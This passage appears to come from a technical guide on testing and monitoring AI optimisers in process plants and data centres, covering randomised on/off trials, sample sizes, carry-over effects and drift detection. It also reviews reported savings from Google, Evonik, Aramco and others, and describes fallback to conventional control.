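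Switching the system on and off is more reliable. For every pair of days, software randomly picks which day the AI is on. Weather, feed and maintenance then affect on-days and off-days alike, apart from chance. Random order is better than a fixed one because staff who know that tomorrow is an off-day may postpone an awkward job until then.

In advisory mode, "on" means the engineer sees the recommendations. The fair comparison is between all on-days and all off-days, including on-days when the engineer rejected every recommendation. If the engineer accepts steam cuts mainly when the feed is easy, steam use will be low on days with accepted advice even if the advice is worthless.

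The analysis can also adjust for conditions, but only those that the AI does not influence, such as feed composition. Adjusting for reflux is a mistake, because the optimiser saves steam by reducing the reflux, and a comparison at equal reflux would hide the whole saving.

### How many days a trial needs

For a comparison of two equal groups of days, the number in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

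where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of daily steam use and $\delta$ the saving to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of finding a difference where there is none at 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real saving of size $\delta$. If daily steam use varies by 8% and the days are independent, a saving of 6% needs

$$n = 2 \times 7.85 \times \left(\frac{8}{6}\right)^2 \approx 28$$

days with the AI and 28 without. A saving of 3% needs 112 of each, or more than seven months in total, because halving the saving quadruples the number of days. The column's expected saving, from 10.0 to 9.625 tonnes, is 3.75%, so it needs 72 of each.

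A plant can shorten the trial by reducing unexplained variation. If adjusting for feed and weather cuts the standard deviation from 8% to 4%, the column needs only 18 days of each kind.

Days are rarely independent, since a difficult feed may last a week. If the correlation between daily deviations is 0.5 for neighbouring days and halves with each further day of separation, the average over a long unbroken period is as uncertain as the average of a third as many independent days. A before-and-after comparison would then need about 216 days on each side instead of 72. Switching within pairs of days is affected much less, because neighbouring days share the same feed and its effect cancels when their results are subtracted.

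The plant should fix the length of the trial beforehand. A manager who checks for significance at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% risk of a false positive, rather than 5%. The plant may always stop early if the product is going out of specification.

Even a well-designed trial may provide little evidence about rare failures. In an earlier example, the column met its specification in 99.2% of hours under the operators and 98.9% with AI advice. Detecting that difference with the same significance and power would take about 16,400 hours each with and without the AI, or nearly two years of each, and longer if bad hours come in clusters. A trial sized for steam savings will therefore nearly always end without evidence that quality got worse, even if it did. The engineer can learn more from the impurity readings, because they show the average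 moving closer to the limit long before the first bad batch.

### Carry-over between periods

Switching the AI on and off works only if the effect of one period ends before the next is measured. If the column takes four hours to settle and the AI is on every other day, the column still reflects the other setting for the first four hours of each day. The measured saving is then (20 − 4)/24, or two thirds, of the true one, so a real saving of 3.75% would appear as 2.5%. Dropping those four hours from each day's data solves this but discards a sixth of the data.

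Dropping the hours after a handover does not fully correct the comparison if the AI shifts energy use into the next period. Suppose the AI saves 100 kWh by letting a building warm up in the last hour of its day, and the conventional controller uses an extra 100 kWh to cool it the next morning. The true saving is zero, but the AI appears to save 200 kWh if every hour is counted and 100 kWh if the morning is dropped. The building should therefore be at the same temperature at every handover, or the analysis should put a value on the difference. For the column, the same applies to the amount and purity of product in the tank.

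Operators also carry over what they learn from the advice to periods when it is off, so the trial will understate how much the advice helps. Google's data-centre operators, for example, reported that they had learned better practices from an AI system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. A plant with several similar units can avoid this problem by introducing the system in each unit at a different time, in random order.

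Some effects are too slow to test by switching the AI's advice on and off from day to day. Evonik and Imubit (2026) announced a pilot at the chemical company Evonik's site in Singapore that will use Imubit's AI to estimate how long a catalyst will last. The system only gives advice. The companies are setting up baselines and measurement methods, and Evonik will decide whether to use the system further after reviewing the results. Setting the baseline early is sensible, but if Evonik wanted to show that the advice makes the catalyst last longer, it would have to compare whole catalyst lives or reactors running side by side.

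### Evonik's column and Aramco's gas plant

Evonik has also reported a saving on a distillation column much like the one in this example. According to Chemical Processing, the subsidiary Evonik Oxeno uses AI models to recommend operating conditions at sites in Marl and Antwerp. The developers trained the models on more than a million process simulations run in advance, so a recommendation takes seconds. One application separates 1-butene, a raw material for plastics, from a mixture of similar hydrocarbons. In a paper published in October 2026, Evonik researchers report that daily steam use fell by 6% on average after operators received a dashboard with the model's advice in late 2024, while the product stayed within its limits.

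Operators still review the recommendations, and automatic transfer to the control system is in development. The 6% is a before-and-after figure, and Chemical Processing mentions no control group, so its wording that the dashboard "was associated with" the reduction is appropriately cautious. Such a saving is plausible for a column that had been making purer product than necessary, but a change in feed, output or heat recovery could produce the same figure. If daily steam use varied by 8%, a 56-day switching trial could establish whether the dashboard caused the reduction, though operators who have used it for two years have probably learned much of what it recommends.

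Engineer Live's *AI agency* describes how Aramco and the automation company Yokogawa installed several AI agents at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents act directly on the process in the unit that removes acid gases, which are absorbed by a liquid called an amine. Engineers trained the agents on a detailed simulator and tested them there against many disturbances before introducing them to one part of the unit at a time. They did not change the plant's interlocks, which stop equipment in dangerous conditions.

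The preliminary results are reductions of 10–15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in power use. Operators also report steadier running and fewer manual interventions. Engineer Live describes no control group, baseline period or adjustment for feed and weather, so readers cannot tell how much of the reduction the agents caused. A simulator is a model, and agents trained on it can learn its errors, although the article claims that the agents need no predefined model and can handle situations outside their training. The stepwise release limited the damage such errors could do. It could also have provided some evidence of benefit if the companies had recorded each part's performance just before and after its agent started.

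### Google's data centres and what followed

In July 2016, Google announced that AI had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40% (Google, 2016). Neural networks recommended the settings expected to use the least energy, and other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that those settings were safe. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), data-centre managers decided whether to carry out each recommendation.

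Google's AI company DeepMind switched the system's recommendations on and off in a working data centre, so it could compare results with and without them. It published a graph of one "typical day", but not the number of days tested, the order of switching or the variation between days. The 40% reduction applies only to the energy used for cooling. DeepMind equates it to a 15% cut in overhead, which is the energy a data centre uses beyond its computers. If overhead was 12% of the computers' energy use, the site's total electricity use would fall by about 1.6%.

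The operators found that carrying out the AI's cooling advice took too much effort, and in 2018 Google let the AI control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system in which the AI reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, discards actions it has little confidence in and picks the settings with the lowest predicted energy use. Software in the cloud checks these settings against limits set by the operators, and the data centre's own control system then checks them against its own limits. Google kept the AI within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

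In nine months, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling rose from 12% to about 30%. These figures compare the AI with the data centres' own past performance, without a control group running at the same time. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to the growing amount of training data, and their graph shows both increasing together. But almost anything that improved steadily over those months, including adjustments by the engineers, would fit the graph equally well.

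Luo and colleagues provide much better evidence. They alternated daily between their AI system and the conventional controller for about three months at each of the two sites. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran equally often on every day of the week. They excluded the two hours after each handover and grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load. They then compared the controllers within each group and weighted the differences by the time spent in those conditions. The AI system used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

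A three-month trial that alternates controllers daily gives each one about 45 days. With a daily standard deviation of 8%, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a saving of 4.7%, so savings of 9% and 13% are unlikely to be noise. The engineers had also tuned the conventional controller beforehand, which makes the comparison stricter. A plant that skips this tuning may credit the AI with savings that an ordinary tune-up would have achieved.

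The results may not hold all year, because the AI saved less in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment had little spare capacity and the AI had fewer choices. Suppose it saves 10% in mild hours and 2% in hot ones. If 30% of the trial's hours are hot, the average saving is 7.6%, but in a summer with 60% hot hours it is 5.2%. The AI also changed during the trial, because it retrained every day and the team fixed software and loosened some limits. The trial therefore measured the whole project, including the engineers' ongoing work, rather than a finished product. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats it as two field experiments, not as proof of a broad, lasting rollout.

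Phaidra (2026), which sells AI for cooling, reported tests of its control agent in working AI data centres, including some of the cloud company CoreWeave's. When the computing load jumped, the agent reduced temperature overshoots by 75–80% compared with well-tuned conventional controllers. This figure is the company's own and measures overshoot, not energy use. The agent also received the computers' power use as an early warning, while the conventional controllers responded only after the coolant warmed up. A simple rule that increases cooling when power rises might have achieved much of the same improvement, so a fairer test would also compare the agent with such a rule.

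| Case | Who acts | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Operators | System on and off, one day published | 40% less cooling energy |
| Google, 2018 | AI, narrow limits | The sites' own past | 12% improvement, rising to about 30% |
| Luo and colleagues, 2022 | AI | Alternating days, about three months | 9% and 13% less energy |
| Evonik, from late 2024 | Operators | Before and after | 6% less steam |
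| Fadhili | AI | None described | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power |
| Phaidra, 2026 | AI | Tests against tuned controllers | 75–80% less overshoot |

The largest percentage savings are mostly reported with the least information about how they were measured. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators can achieve. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) adds that researchers rarely connect a forecast's accuracy to the energy it saves. A buyer should therefore use these figures to justify running a trial, not to predict its result.

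### When an approval expires

A successful trial is evidence about one model, on one set of equipment, over one period. Luo and colleagues describe how quickly these conditions change. Chillers lose efficiency over months as dirt and scale build up, then recover at once when cleaned. Temperature sensors drift, and their readings jump when a technician recalibrates them. The software that passed the AI's settings to the equipment also changed several times during the trial.

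Repairing a fault can cause a new problem if the AI has learned to compensate for the fault. At one of the sites, a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the water was limited to 45 °F. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave 45 °F in the pipe. If a technician had then recalibrated the chiller's sensor to match the pipe's, the same setting would have produced water 2 °F above the limit until the model adapted. Maintenance staff therefore need to know which sensors the AI uses, and the AI should return to advisory mode when they work on one.

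Retraining replaces the approved model. A system that retrains daily, as this one did, cannot have a three-month trial for every version. The plant can instead approve the retraining procedure, provided each new model passes a fixed set of tests before the plant uses it. These should include the tests on cause and effect.

Using the optimiser can also make new plant data misleading for retraining. Once it controls the column, it adjusts the steam to cancel the effect of each difficult feed, so the new records appear to show that steam has no effect on impurity, as they did under the automatic controller described earlier. If the developer retrains the model on these records alone, the optimiser will choose the lowest steam flow allowed, 9.5 tonnes. At that flow, the impurity is 0.50% with the normal feed, exactly the customers' limit, and exceeds the limit with a harder feed.

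Deliberately varying the settings prevents this. Luo and colleagues' AI tried a promising but uncertain action 5% of the time. The old controller's records were about ten times as large as the data this AI generated, but they varied too little to separate the effects of individual settings, so the team ended up training only on the AI's data. On the column, it would be enough to keep the original step tests in the training data and repeat a few each year.

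| Event | What to check before relying on the system again |
|---|---|
| Someone replaces or recalibrates an analyser | Readings against laboratory samples |
| Someone cleans or replaces trays or a heat exchanger | The response to a step test |
| The developer or supplier changes the model | Fixed tests, then a period in shadow mode |
| Feed or product moves outside the range of the trial | Predictions in the new range, with a person approving each change |
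| Prices change a lot | Whether the optimiser now prefers settings that nobody has tested |

### Monitoring limits

Gradual drift triggers none of these events, so plant staff also have to monitor the model's errors. In *Governing Forecasts Over Time*, Zhu names three warning signs: errors that move in one direction, spread out more, or cluster in certain periods. An average error can hide all three. Staff may then keep the model, refit it with new data or change its structure. On the column, slowly fouling trays would call for a refit. If a broken tray lets vapour bypass the liquid, the old equations may no longer describe the column.

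A limit on individual errors detects large faults but is slow to notice small ones. The rule described earlier returns the steam to 10.0 tonnes if one laboratory sample is more than 0.05 points worse than predicted. A cumulative sum is more sensitive. With $e_t$ for the laboratory result minus the prediction, the software calculates

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + e_t - 0.01)$$

and raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds 0.10. Take six successive errors of 0.03, 0.02, 0.04, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04. None reaches 0.05, but the sum goes from 0.02 to 0.03, 0.06, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.11, so the alarm comes at the sixth sample, after two days.

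If the prediction errors normally have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the impurity drifts 0.02 points above the prediction, the cumulative sum takes about 10 samples to detect the drift and the single-sample limit takes about 15. At three samples a day, the cumulative sum gives a false alarm about once in ten months and the single-sample limit about once in 54 days. The column should still have both checks, because the single-sample limit reacts immediately to a large error.

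Neither will reveal a wrong slope while the steam hardly changes, but a small repeat of the step test will. If the engineer raises the steam by 0.2 tonnes and averages four independent analyser readings before and four after, the averages should differ by 0.08 points, with a standard error of 0.014. If the slope had halved, the difference would be 0.04, which is far enough from 0.08 to notice.

A plant's results can worsen for reasons other than a faulty model, so monitoring them does not replace monitoring the model. In a simulation by Rebello and colleagues, the composition of the gas entering a separation plant suddenly changed, which triggered the retraining rule described earlier. The optimiser then shortened the feeding part of each cycle from 191 to 132 seconds, and carbon dioxide recovery returned to 90.0%. Productivity was still 19% lower than before the change, mostly because the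 new gas contained less methane to recover. An engineer who looked only at productivity would have wrongly concluded that retraining had failed. The simulation was also a favourable case because the gas stayed the same while the plant collected new training data, whereas in a real plant it might have changed again.

### Returning to conventional control

Every stage after shadow mode needs a way to return control to the conventional controller. At Luo and colleagues' two sites, that controller ran the plant by default, and the AI took over only when the building's operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action, for example because its constraints contradicted each other. The developers and the building-management company could also switch the AI off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations.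 After a manual shutdown, a person had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume. This is a good rule for plants in general, because an AI that resumes by itself may repeat the same mistake before anyone has found the cause.

The handover can upset the process, so Google's system makes the transition gradually. On the column, going from 9.625 to 10.0 tonnes in one step is harmless, but a larger change might flood the trays with vapour and liquid, so the software should limit how fast the value changes. The software should also keep working if the AI or its network connection fails, so the fallback has to run on the plant's own controllers.

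A fallback can go out of date, as a model can. If the trays have fouled since the trial, 10.0 tonnes may no longer keep the impurity below the limit, and operators may have forgotten how to run the column without advice. The plant can check for both problems by turning the AI off for one randomly chosen day in 20, which costs about €4,900 a year at €270 of lost savings a day. The off-days also give a rough, continuing measure of the AI's benefit. With a daily standard deviation of 8%, a year of them has an 80% chance of detecting a saving of 5.4%, but the column's saving is only 3.75%. If adjusting for feed and weather reduces the standard deviation to 4%, the detectable saving falls to 2.7%, and the plant can check each year whether the optimiser is still worth running.
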